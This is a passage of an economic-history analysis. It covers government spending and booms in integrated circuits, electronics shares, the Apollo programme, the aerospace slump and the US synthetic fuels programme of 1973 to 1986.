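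None of the armed forces' own research programmes produced the integrated circuit. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the government's role in microelectronics, lists what they tried. The Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, an automated way of assembling circuits that was obsolete by the time it worked. The Army spent $26 million on stackable modules. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without parts that matched ordinary components. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then found a way to mass-produce chips.

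Private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using chips in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the guidance computer of its Apollo Moon programme, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic's figures show how the market developed, though those for the first three years are partly estimates. The last column is total sales minus government purchases.

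| Year | Total US chip sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Writers often give Apollo most of the credit. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American chips by the mid-1960s. That figure could be right for 1964 but not for 1965. The whole government bought 72 per cent in 1965, and Minuteman overtook Apollo as the largest customer that year, according to the Computer History Museum, so NASA's share must have been below 36 per cent.

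Chip prices fell quickly. A chart in Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 for 1970. A steady fall between those prices would be about 35 per cent a year, giving about $13 in 1964, $8.50 in 1965, $5.50 in 1966 and $3.60 in 1967. In May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked in a headline whether a price war had begun.

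Government orders helped to bring prices down. Chip makers waste less material and time as they gain experience, so a large early order lowers the cost of later ones. In the middle and late 1950s, the armed forces paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. They usually wanted at least two suppliers for each part, which obliged companies to share know-how.

### The boom in electronics shares

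Investors had become excited about electronics before there was much of a chip market. From 1959 until share prices fell in early 1962, a record number of American companies sold shares to the public for the first time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1963), which regulates American share markets, counted 192 first offerings in fashionable industries in 1959 and 437 in 1961. Electronics and electrical equipment made up the largest group, with more than 200 in 1961. The SEC found that in many cases the enthusiasm was based on little more than "magic words" in a company's name or description.

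Share prices could swing sharply. Seaboard Electronics sold shares at $5.50 in July 1961, and within a week dealers were offering $15.50 for them. By November 1962 they were offering $2.25. The SEC also followed 22 new issues, not all in electronics, which it chose because they had risen as soon as trading began. By November 1962, 13 had fallen below their original price, ten of them by half or more, while seven were still above it. Because of how the SEC chose them, these issues do not show how the average new company fared.

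Lotfi connects the boom to the Cold War. After Sputnik, the government awarded large contracts for missiles and satellites, and investors began to see research spending as a sign of future profit. Defence orders were important to the companies. The government bought 48 per cent of American semiconductors in 1960.

But the timing suggests that government orders alone did not drive the last and wildest stage. Government purchases of semiconductors fell from $258 million in 1960 to $222 million in 1961, when the number of new share issues peaked. Semiconductors are an imperfect guide to the whole industry, however. Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963) valued the electronics market at $15.1 billion, and semiconductor sales that year were only about 4 per cent of that. Investors may also have been buying in hope of later contracts.

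Some causes of the boom were unrelated to defence. Shares in printing, photography and sporting goods companies also became popular. Stockbrokers made shares scarce by penalising customers who sold quickly, and some waited days before telling customers they had bought shares. Defence spending does not explain why investors paid three times the issue price for Seaboard, although it gave electronics companies real income and salesmen a persuasive story.

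The fall hurt shareholders but did not stop the industry. Shares in established companies such as IBM and Xerox dropped sharply in 1962 but soon recovered. In March 1964 the magazine Electronics reported that investors in smaller companies now preferred industrial electronics firms with solid earnings to military suppliers, and that the latest fad was for data-processing companies. By 1967 technology shares were booming again.

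### Why computing had no lasting bust

Twice between 1960 and 1971, private demand for semiconductors made up for lost defence orders, the reverse of what Chatham House suggests could happen after an AI crash. Between 1960 and 1964 government purchases fell by about a quarter, from $258 million to $192 million, while sales to other customers rose by about 70 per cent. Government purchases fell again from $303 million in 1967 to $193 million in 1971. Total sales dipped in 1970 but were higher in 1971 than in 1967.

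Many of these customers started buying chips as prices fell, because a $20 chip was worth buying for a missile but too expensive for most office equipment. Companies had also found profitable civilian uses for computers. According to the National Research Council, the commercial computer industry became independent of government in the early 1960s, when airlines were adopting computerised reservations and IBM was about to launch System/360 for business users.

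Military demand also faded gradually. Federal contracts still paid for about 35 per cent of IBM's research and development in 1963. Nuclear weapons laboratories kept ordering the fastest computers available, and Minuteman II was only beginning to need chips when the share boom ended. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, opened an office that supported long-term computing research. By 1965 the office was spending $15 million a year.

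### Wise policy or luck?

The Air Force claimed credit for the integrated circuit. In his foreword to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written in the mid-1960s, General Bernard Schriever attributed the chip's success to "wise policy direction", his command's management and industry's "spirited response". The document presents the chip as the first practical result of molecular electronics. Slomovic's version is more convincing, because Kilby's chip had parts that matched ordinary components and he built it without Air Force money. She also quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored research.

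The government was poor at predicting which technology would succeed, but it was a good customer. The armed forces knew they needed smaller, more reliable circuits. They explored several approaches, and when a company produced something better, they paid for it within a few years. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract even though it had not given up on its own approach. Buying this way made an early wrong guess matter less, so the outcome was only partly luck.

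Luck mattered more in the fit between military and civilian needs. In the 1960s a chip small and reliable enough for a missile was also close to what computer makers wanted. By the late 1970s the armed forces needed chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, while manufacturers had much larger markets elsewhere. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, again using several contractors and approaches. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The programme met its early technical targets, but Intel refused to take part, and companies outside it developed similar chips with their own money. Slomovic thinks that, besides the change in the market, officials had become less willing to take risks.

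SAGE is harder to defend as industrial policy. The Navy and the Air Force spent $17.4 million on Whirlwind, and MIT alone later earned $25 million in royalties on core memory. Deploying SAGE cost more than 400 times as much as Whirlwind. SAGE gave IBM manufacturing experience and trained thousands of programmers, but a much smaller network could have provided many of the same benefits. The case for building the full network depends on how likely a bomber attack was in the few years before missiles became the main danger.

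## The space race and the aerospace slump, 1957 to 1975

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans concluded that it was ahead in space and would soon have enough missiles to destroy their cities. The Soviet Union did lead in space for several years, but the prediction about missiles was wrong. American intelligence agencies had largely established this by September 1961, four months after President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing.

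### The missile gap

President Eisenhower took Sputnik calmly. In Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, his staff secretary recalls that he did not see the satellite itself as a threat, but had worried for years about the long-range missiles it implied. The public was more alarmed, especially after the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television in December 1957.

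The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles faster and in greater numbers than the United States. Few people could check it, because foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union and, for most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no well-placed spies in its missile programme. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was already mass-producing the missiles.

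American estimates of Soviet missile strength varied with the interests of the people who made them. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, while the Air Force expected about 200, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA's figure was in between. All of these estimates were too high. The Air Force, which made the highest, also had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat because it operated America's long-range bombers and missiles. Government rules left most military intelligence to the armed services, so they were assessing the threat on which their own budgets depended. Politicians who opposed Eisenhower then used leaked estimates against him.

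Some officials had doubts early. In April 1960 a working group from the armed services and the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. That August the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. But analysts had to show that missiles did not exist, which required photographs of almost every place they could be.

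By September 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies had enough evidence to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The declassified estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, includes a dissent from the head of Air Force intelligence, who thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 for that date. In October 1963 the agencies counted 105 to 120 in operation, plus about 15 at the test range, according to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. That was close to the majority's forecast and about half the Air Force's.

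The agencies also learned that the Soviet Union had deployed its first intercontinental missile on only four launchers. The rocket worked well for space flights but was too cumbersome to make a good weapon. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably from 1959.

The danger remained under the new estimate. Even a few missiles could destroy several American cities, and the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. According to Bird and Bird, the estimate gave the government a basis for rationalising its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Even so, the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

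### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, and told the magazine *Missiles and Rockets* that the United States was losing a strategic space race. In office he was more cautious. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build intercontinental missiles. When NASA, the civilian space agency set up by Eisenhower in 1958, asked for a 30 per cent budget increase, Kennedy agreed to speed up work on large rockets but put off the broader decision.

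Kennedy changed his mind after two humiliations in April 1961. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and a few days later a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba by exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. As Gisler and Sornette recount, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked for advice from Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who led NASA's rocket development. Von Braun told him that the Soviets did not have a rocket that could send a crew to the Moon. This made a landing attractive, because both countries would have to build a new rocket and the Soviet head start would matter less.

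On 25 May Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By late July Congress had authorised a space budget 60 per cent larger than Eisenhower had requested in January.

The missile gap helped create the alarm about space, but it was not the immediate reason for Apollo. Officials already had grounds to doubt the gap when Kennedy committed to a Moon landing. But the Soviet lead in human space flight was real, and Kennedy wanted to overcome it for the sake of American prestige and influence. A Moon landing had little direct military value, and by 1963 the Air Force had decided that its interests lay closer to Earth.

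Khrushchev publicly distanced his country from a Moon race in 1963, but the Soviet government secretly approved a landing programme in 1964. The United States therefore had a rival, though a weaker one than many Americans feared. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, between 1969 and 1972.

### Funding fell before the landing

NASA's budget more than quadrupled in five years and then began to fall. The NASA and Apollo figures below are from Gisler and Sornette, and the last column is NASA's budget divided by their GDP figures.

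| Fiscal year | NASA ($ million) | Apollo ($ million) | NASA at 2006 prices ($ billion) | NASA as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | – | 5.3 | 0.18% |
| 1962 | 1,672 | 160 | 9.0 | 0.29% |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 617 | 19.6 | 0.59% |
| 1964 | 3,975 | 2,273 | 20.9 | 0.60% |
| 1965 | 4,271 | 2,615 | 22.1 | 0.59% |
| 1966 | 4,512 | 2,967 | 22.7 | 0.57% |
| 1967 | 4,175 | 2,916 | 20.4 | 0.50% |
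| 1968 | 3,971 | 2,556 | 18.6 | 0.44% |
| 1969 | 3,194 | 2,025 | 14.2 | 0.32% |
| 1970 | 3,114 | 1,686 | 13.2 | 0.30% |
| 1971 | 2,555 | 914 | 10.3 | 0.23% |
| 1972 | 2,508 | 601 | 9.7 | 0.20% |

Other records give higher totals but the same peak year. In a working-paper version of *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) put NASA's 1966 budget at $5.9 billion, or 4.4 per cent of federal spending. In either series, NASA took less than 1 per cent of GDP, a much smaller share than the nineteenth-century railways took.

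NASA's workforce peaked a year earlier, in 1965, when the agency employed 34,300 people directly and its contractors employed another 376,700 on its projects. The total was about 411,000, up from about 41,000 in 1960.

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. NASA's budget for the fiscal year that had ended three weeks earlier was 29 per cent below its peak, or 37 per cent below after inflation. Some of this fall was to be expected. A project like Apollo needs the most people while engineers are designing and building the equipment, so its costs peak before it is finished.

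Congress was losing interest in projects beyond the Moon landing. In 1967 it cut Apollo by only 2 per cent but the rest of NASA by nearly a fifth. A White House survey of congressional leaders at the end of 1966 had found that most wanted to protect the landing and save money on later projects. The war in Vietnam was adding to the budget deficit, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts and damaged confidence in the agency. NASA's administrator, James Webb, tried unsuccessfully to get the budget raised again by appealing to Cold War rivalry.

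Congress cut NASA's budget while the race was still on, even though the Cold War continued and the head of the agency was still using it as an argument. This fits poorly with the claim that security framing prolongs spending. The framing may have protected the Moon landing, which had a deadline and a rival, but it did not protect the space programme as a whole. One reason may be that NASA was competing for money with the Vietnam War, which had a stronger claim to be a matter of national security.

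Contracts did not lock in enough political support to protect NASA's budget either. In 1965 Webb told President Johnson that NASA's money had reached 20,000 companies, and that $331 million had gone to 120 cities in states with high unemployment. But ten companies received nearly 70 per cent of the contract money that year, and members of Congress complained that most of it went to a handful of states. Members from other states had less reason to defend the budget.

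There is some evidence from 1963 of a delay between the case for Apollo weakening and its funding falling. That July the *New York Times* declared the lunar programme in crisis, after a study put the chance of a landing by the end of the decade at about one in ten. Scientists complained that Apollo was taking money from other research. Congress still raised the budget for three more years. However, the landing took place on time, so the study is a poor marker of when the case for Apollo weakened.

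Apollo fits the pattern of a contest, in which spending stops once someone has won, much better than SAGE does. Within 14 months of the first Moon landing, NASA had cancelled three of the planned missions, and the remaining crews flew mostly in spacecraft it had already ordered. The last crew to visit the Moon left in December 1972. The final Apollo spacecraft to fly docked with a Soviet one in July 1975.

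### Was Apollo a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette argue that Apollo was a clear case of a social bubble, in which collective over-enthusiasm drew in more money and effort than the likely benefits justified. In their account, a small group of politicians and engineers deliberately started the process, and excitement then spread from person to person until the programme needed little further promotion.

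Their evidence includes how quickly the budget rose and fell and how the public behaved. Huge crowds travelled to Florida to watch launches, and shops sold large numbers of space toys. Before a flight in 1965, the astronaut Virgil Grissom said that the conquest of space was "worth the risk of life"; he was one of the three men who died in the 1967 fire. Around the time of the first landing, many people expected permanent bases on the Moon and Mars by 2000. Interest faded so quickly that news coverage of the second landing, four months later, already showed signs of apathy.

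The opinion polls are weaker evidence of a mania than Gisler and Sornette suggest. In 1964 between 64 and 69 per cent of Americans favoured a Moon landing. In the summer of 1965 a third wanted to cut the space budget, rising later to 40 per cent. Gisler and Sornette count everyone else as a supporter, which gives approval of 66 and then 60 per cent. But only 16 per cent wanted to spend more in 1965, and only 14 per cent did later. The public seems to have mildly favoured the space programme and grown more doubtful about its cost.

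The companies and politicians involved were also more careful than the word "bubble" implies. Most contractors kept their other business so they would not depend too heavily on space. Johnson later denied that the country had ever made a lasting commitment, because NASA had to justify its budget to Congress every year. The astronauts' and test pilots' willingness to risk their lives shows courage and curiosity, but it is weak evidence of whether the government was spending too much.

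A more basic difficulty is that Apollo had no share price to compare with likely earnings. Its main product was prestige, and people who value that prestige differently will disagree about whether the spending was excessive, and so whether there was a bubble.

Unlike investors in a stock bubble, who are wrong about the future, Apollo's promoters delivered what they had promised. Kennedy said that Americans would reach the Moon by the end of the decade, and they did. The bases and Mars expeditions that were supposed to follow never happened, but Congress spent little on them. Even if there was a bubble in hopes for space, most of the money went to the Moon landings, which succeeded.

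### What the spending did for the economy

Supporters of Apollo also promised it would make the country richer. Webb wrote about revolutionary materials and manufacturing methods. Politicians still call for new "moonshots" in medicine and climate technology, partly because they believe the first one paid for itself. Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this belief for manufacturing between 1947 and 1992 in *Moonshot*, published in the American Economic Review, and found "only modest economic effects".

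NASA was in a hurry and chose companies that were already good at what it needed. Those companies might have grown quickly without a space programme, so comparing growth in places with and without NASA contracts would not reliably show the programme's effect. Kantor and Whalley needed a way to identify the industries that a space race would favour without looking at NASA's choices.

To measure space capability, economists used a computer to compare the scientific terms in American patents from before 1958 with those in declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which describe what a country needed to reach space. They counted an industry in a particular county as having a high space capability if its patents resembled the later Soviet technology. For example, a county's electronics companies might have been working on satellite-like devices before NASA existed to buy them.

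They then made three comparisons at once: between the years before and after the space race began, between places with high and low space capability, and between all other industries and the two that received nearly 90 per cent of NASA's manufacturing contracts, electronics and transport equipment (which includes aircraft). The data cover 86 urban counties and 19 industries. Before 1958 the favoured industries and places had not been growing faster than the rest, so later differences are more likely to result from the space race.

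The table shows the 2023 version's detailed estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages. Value added is the value of factories' output minus the cost of their materials.

| Effect on space industries in high-capability places | 1959 to 1972 | 1973 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4% | −2% |

Neither productivity figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Factories grew by adding workers and equipment, but did not produce more from each unit of labour and capital. Kantor and Whalley also found no sign that other industries in the same county benefited. If knowledge had been spreading slowly from space companies to their neighbours, the benefits should have grown over the years, but they did not.

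The published study estimates a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, so each extra dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The multiplier was 1.6 in the 2023 version, close to other estimates for public spending. A change that large suggests that the number depends heavily on the method. The productivity finding is more secure because it appears in both versions.

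Even that finding does not rule out wider benefits. The study leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its grants to universities and everything outside manufacturing. It also compares places, so it would miss a benefit that reached the whole country at once. Apollo's chip purchases may be an example, since they helped to lower prices for every later customer. Kantor and Whalley had to measure productivity from revenue, which would not properly capture the gain from cheaper chips. A factory that makes twice as many chips and sells each for half the price looks no more productive by that measure. They did compare whole industries across the country and again found that space industries had grown without becoming more productive, but they regard this as a weaker test.

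Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined and sped up existing technology. He said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that governments should expect more from paying for basic science. Ciaffi and Deleidi (2026) are more optimistic about public research in general. They find that it supports long-term growth and that military and civil research have similar effects. Both results can be true if Apollo involved less research and more building than most programmes in Ciaffi and Deleidi's data.

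Whalley argues that economic results are the wrong test, and that people should ask how much they value sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back. Kantor also accepts that the geopolitical benefits were real. This is a fair defence of Apollo, whose official aim was never to raise factory productivity, but it gives up one of the usual arguments for the spending, which is that it produced economic spillovers. If those spillovers were small, the landing itself had to be worth most of the $22 billion to $25 billion that the country spent on it. Gisler and Sornette suggest that the same money might have done more to win the Cold War if the government had spent it on defence or the domestic economy. Nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much either use of the money would have helped.

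### The aerospace slump

American aerospace companies employed more than 1.4 million people in 1968 and fewer than 1 million in 1971. Unemployment among engineers rose from less than 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. This was only half the national rate, but many of those who lost their jobs had specialised in aircraft or rockets and lived in places where few other employers wanted those skills.

NASA's cuts contributed to the slump, but the agency's budget had already been falling for two years when aerospace employment peaked. Until then, the Vietnam War and a boom in jet airliners had created jobs faster than NASA's contractors were losing them.

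After 1968 the aerospace industry lost work from NASA, the Pentagon and the airlines at the same time. Between the 1968 and 1971 fiscal years, NASA's budget fell by $1.4 billion, and Pentagon spending on weapons and equipment fell from roughly $23 billion to $19 billion as the United States withdrew from Vietnam. NASA therefore accounted for about a quarter of the combined cut. It may have accounted for a larger share of the aerospace jobs lost to federal cuts, because the Pentagon's total also includes ships, vehicles and ammunition. Its share of all aerospace job losses was smaller than its share of those caused by federal cuts, because airlines were cutting their orders too.

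The places that gained most from the space race do not seem to have suffered a lasting bust. Kantor and Whalley estimate that space industries there employed about 43 per cent more people between 1973 and 1992 than they otherwise would have. Their data come from manufacturing censuses held about every five years, so the estimates could miss a deep but short slump in 1970 and 1971. In research, a large part of American radio astronomy collapsed when the Defense Department stopped paying for it, according to Gisler and Sornette.

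The most famous collapse was in the Seattle area, where Boeing's workforce fell from about 100,000 in the late 1960s to fewer than 40,000 by the end of 1971. Local unemployment rose above 12 per cent, about twice the national rate. Seattle depended mainly on airliners. Boeing was also a large NASA contractor, with a 1963 contract worth about $419 million to build the first stages of ten Moon rockets, but it assembled those in New Orleans. Airlines had ordered too many planes in the mid-1960s, and a recession in 1970 slowed the growth in passengers. Boeing went nearly a year and a half without a new order from an American airline, just as it was paying for the launch of its 747 jumbo jet.

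The worst local damage thus came mostly from a commercial boom, though defence and space cuts also made it harder for engineers to find other work. This counts against the claim that security framing makes corrections worse, although one city is weak evidence. Government demand did not cushion the fall in airline orders because it was falling at the same time, for separate reasons.

Boeing also lost the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner designed to fly faster than sound. Kennedy had announced the programme in 1963 in response to the British-French Concorde, and the Soviet Union was soon building a supersonic airliner as well. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Boeing cut several thousand jobs as a result, but most of the layoffs in Seattle had already taken place by then.

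Supporters of the aircraft talked more about prestige and exports than about military danger, so it is only a partial example of security framing. Still, the United States was losing this race when it gave up. Both foreign aircraft had flown by March 1969, while Boeing had not finished a prototype. An official review that year was largely unfavourable, and opponents objected to the aircraft's cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. President Nixon kept the programme going, but Congress stopped it in 1971, after the government had spent close to $1 billion. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, so the United States probably avoided a much larger loss by dropping out.

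## Synthetic fuels in the United States, 1973 to 1986

The United States had a stronger security case for synthetic fuel than for a supersonic airliner, because its economy ran partly on oil that foreign governments could withhold. In 1980 Congress created a corporation that might eventually have committed $88 billion to making oil and gas from coal and shale. The corporation closed less than six years later, after oil prices had fallen and most of the companies involved had given up.

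### Oil and gas from coal and rock

Coal contains much less hydrogen than oil or natural gas, so making either from coal means adding hydrogen or removing carbon. In gasification, hot coal reacts with steam and oxygen to make carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Operators clean the mixture, adjust its proportions and pass it over a catalyst, which produces methane, the main component of natural gas:

CO + 3H₂ → CH₄ + H₂O.

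Other catalysts turn the same two gases into liquid fuel through the Fischer-Tropsch process. Direct liquefaction skips the gas stage and forces hydrogen into the coal under high pressure. The chemist Friedrich Bergius patented this method in Germany in 1913 (Gerali, *Synthetic Fuels*, 2019).

Oil shale is a rock containing kerogen, solid organic matter that has not yet turned into oil. Crushing the rock and heating it to about 500°C releases oil vapour, which condenses into a liquid. The process leaves a great deal of waste rock.

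The chemistry was old, but American companies had little experience using it on a large scale. No one had built a plant that could make 50,000 barrels a day. Hans Landsberg of the research institute Resources for the Future wrote in its magazine, Resources, in 1986 that such a plant would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, cover about a square mile and use 7 million tons of coal a year.

### From the embargo to the Energy Security Act

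Before 1973, imported oil was cheap and the government ran only a "feeble" pilot programme to make fuel from coal, according to *Why It Is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies*. That October, Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States because it supported Israel. The government and energy companies with cash to invest then became more interested in synthetic fuel.

The United States did not create a large synthetic fuels programme until after a second oil crisis. President Ford proposed a $100 billion energy finance corporation in 1975, but alarm over the first crisis had faded by then and Congress never passed the proposal. His successor, Jimmy Carter, was cautious about synthetic fuel at first and turned down extra money for demonstration plants in May 1978. In July 1979 he proposed spending $88 billion on synthetic fuel.

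*Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz 2013) describes how the Iranian revolution led politicians to try to outdo one another on synthetic fuels. A House committee introduced a $2 billion plan, the full House passed one for $3 billion, and a Senate committee began considering $5 billion before Carter announced his own. Few lobbyists had asked for anything so large. Oil companies and environmental groups opposed Carter's plan, and the coal industry supported it reluctantly. Pressure from contractors and their local politicians, the usual explanation for such spending, therefore does not account for how this programme began. Breetz traces it partly to the White House's long effort to tax oil companies, since the plan gave Carter a use for the revenue.

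The danger was real, but officials and the public misjudged parts of it. In 1979, crude imports equalled more than a third of US consumption of petroleum products. However, world supply in the first quarter of that year was only about 5 per cent below normal, because other exporters made up most of Iran's losses. Carter's energy secretary had warned him in January that the greatest short-term danger was public panic and hoarding. By the summer, drivers were queuing for petrol. Many officials and companies made a costlier mistake by assuming that oil would keep getting scarcer and more expensive.

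Synthetic fuel is a case of security framing without an arms race, since the oil exporters were not trying to build shale plants first. But they could make American plants unprofitable by cutting the price of oil, which is partly why companies wanted government guarantees.

### What Congress promised

Carter signed the *Energy Security Act* on 30 June 1980. It set a national goal of having the capacity to produce at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The 2 million figure comes from the text of the law, but later accounts often give other figures for 1992. Landsberg and Michael Coda put it at 2.2 million in a 1983 article in Resources, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985) gives 1.5 million. Carter had originally asked for 2.5 million by 1990, according to Time magazine.

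The first of the programme's two parts amended the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for military purposes. Congress declared energy a "strategic and critical material" and told the president to take immediate action to produce synthetic fuel for defence. He could agree to buy the fuel, lend to producers or guarantee their loans. *A Billion Here, A Billion There*, an analysis published that year by the lawyer Dana Contratto, says about $5 billion was available for early projects, including $3 billion for defence needs. The Pentagon formally had the leading role, but the Department of Energy was to run the programme.

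Military demand could not justify the whole plan. In 1978 American military ships, aircraft and vehicles used about 413,000 barrels a day. The plan's 1987 goal was higher than that, and its 1992 goal was nearly five times as much.

The second part created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body with a board appointed by the president. It could commit up to $20 billion, minus whatever the early projects used. It had to give Congress a detailed strategy by mid-1984 and could ask for up to $68 billion more. Contratto reports that supporters expected the first phase to produce ten to twelve plants, each of a different kind, and the second phase to add about 40 more based on what companies had learned.

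Congress preferred that the corporation use price guarantees, under which the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. The Union Oil Company had a guarantee of $42.50 a barrel for a shale plant in Colorado designed to make 10,000 barrels a day. If oil sold for $30, the government would owe $12.50 on each barrel, or about $46 million a year at full output. If the plant produced nothing, the government would owe nothing, whereas under a loan guarantee it owes the most when a project fails.

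### The price the plants needed

In 1981 synthetic fuel seemed almost competitive. Harry Perry reported in Resources that estimates for a barrel of liquid fuel from coal ranged from $35 to $50, though he expected the actual cost to be higher. American refiners paid an average of about $37 a barrel for imported oil that year. According to the Heritage Foundation, forecasts commonly accepted under Carter put the 1990 price of oil at around $115 a barrel, or at least $45 after adjusting for inflation.

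Then estimated costs rose while oil prices fell. Exxon owned 60 per cent of Colony, the largest planned shale project, which was to produce 45,000 barrels a day in western Colorado. In the spring of 1982 Exxon announced that the project's estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion. According to Landsberg and Coda, the investment would have exceeded $150,000 per barrel of daily capacity, and the oil would have cost about $100 a barrel.

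Most of that cost came from construction. Suppose a plant runs 330 days a year and its owners need a 15 per cent annual return on their investment. At $150,000 for each barrel of daily capacity, they must charge about $68 a barrel to earn that return, before paying for mining and operation. At Colony's original estimate, the figure is about $35.

Imported oil fell to about $29 a barrel in 1983, $27 in 1985 and $14 in 1986. By April 1985 many analysts expected oil to cost less than $50 a barrel in 1990, while synthetic fuel was projected to cost $92. The $92 figure appears to be in 1990 money, because the Heritage Foundation says synthetic fuel at that cost would have been attractive at the oil prices forecast under Carter. Imported oil averaged about $22 in 1990, far below even the 1985 forecast.

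### Great Plains and the other plants

By the start of 1983, only two major plants were under construction. Together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, about 6 per cent of the goal for 1987. Both had received government help before the corporation existed or was fully operational.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota turned lignite, a low-grade coal, into gas. The Department of Energy guaranteed its loan in January 1982, when oil prices had been falling for most of a year. Five energy companies finished the plant in December 1984 for about $2 billion. They borrowed $1.54 billion of this and put in $493 million themselves. The loan came from a federal bank, so the government was both lender and guarantor.

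The Great Plains partners applied to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation for more help in 1984, before they had finished building the plant. Their financial projections were worsening, according to *Financial Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The corporation tentatively agreed to up to $790 million in price guarantees, and later approved up to $720 million on condition that the Department of Energy changed the repayment terms of the guaranteed loan. The department refused because energy prices were too low to make the project economical, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985). The partners defaulted on 1 August 1985.

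This is close to a soft budget constraint. The corporation was willing to rescue Great Plains but needed the department's consent, so having two funders imposed some discipline. However, the department refused only after the construction money had been spent.

The plant itself worked well. The Department of Energy took it over and kept it running, and it produced slightly more gas than planned. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) reports that revenue exceeded expenses by about $110 million over the next three and a quarter years. That figure excludes wear on the plant and the cost of building it. The profit also depended on 25-year contracts that required four pipeline companies to pay more than the market price, so gas buyers were subsidising the plant too.

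The government sold Great Plains to a local electricity cooperative in October 1988. It valued the deal at $600 million, but GAO valued it at about $203 million, mainly because the government had counted $300 million in tax credits that the buyer agreed not to claim. GAO's figure was about an eighth of the $1.64 billion that the guarantee had cost. The plant was still making gas in the 2020s, although GAO had projected that the new owner could run out of cash by 1991 or 1992.

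Other projects were smaller or less successful. Union Oil's shale plant had serious technical trouble and was not producing in early 1986. It later produced oil at well below its planned rate until the company closed it in 1991. The Cool Water plant in California began turning coal into gas for electricity in 1984 and did well. A Dow plant in Louisiana was still under construction when the Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed.

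### Why the totals differ

Writers give very different figures for the programme because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $88 billion | The most that the corporation might have committed over both phases, if Congress had approved the second |
| $20 billion | The limit for the first phase, including the early projects |
| Nearly $15 billion | What the corporation could still draw on in early 1983 |
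| $1.14 billion | The maximum price guarantees for the Union, Dow and Cool Water plants |
| $1.64 billion | What the Department of Energy paid because of the Great Plains loan guarantee |
| $3.1 billion (1999 prices) | The department's research and demonstration spending on coal liquids and shale oil, 1978 to 2000 |
| $4.4 billion (1999 prices) | Private spending in the same fields over the same period |

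The last two figures are sums from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Fossil Energy Programs* (2001). Exxon, Union Oil (later Unocal) and Occidental spent most of the private money on shale, largely independently of the government. The limits on commitments also overstate likely spending because Congress told the corporation to count each price guarantee at its maximum possible cost.

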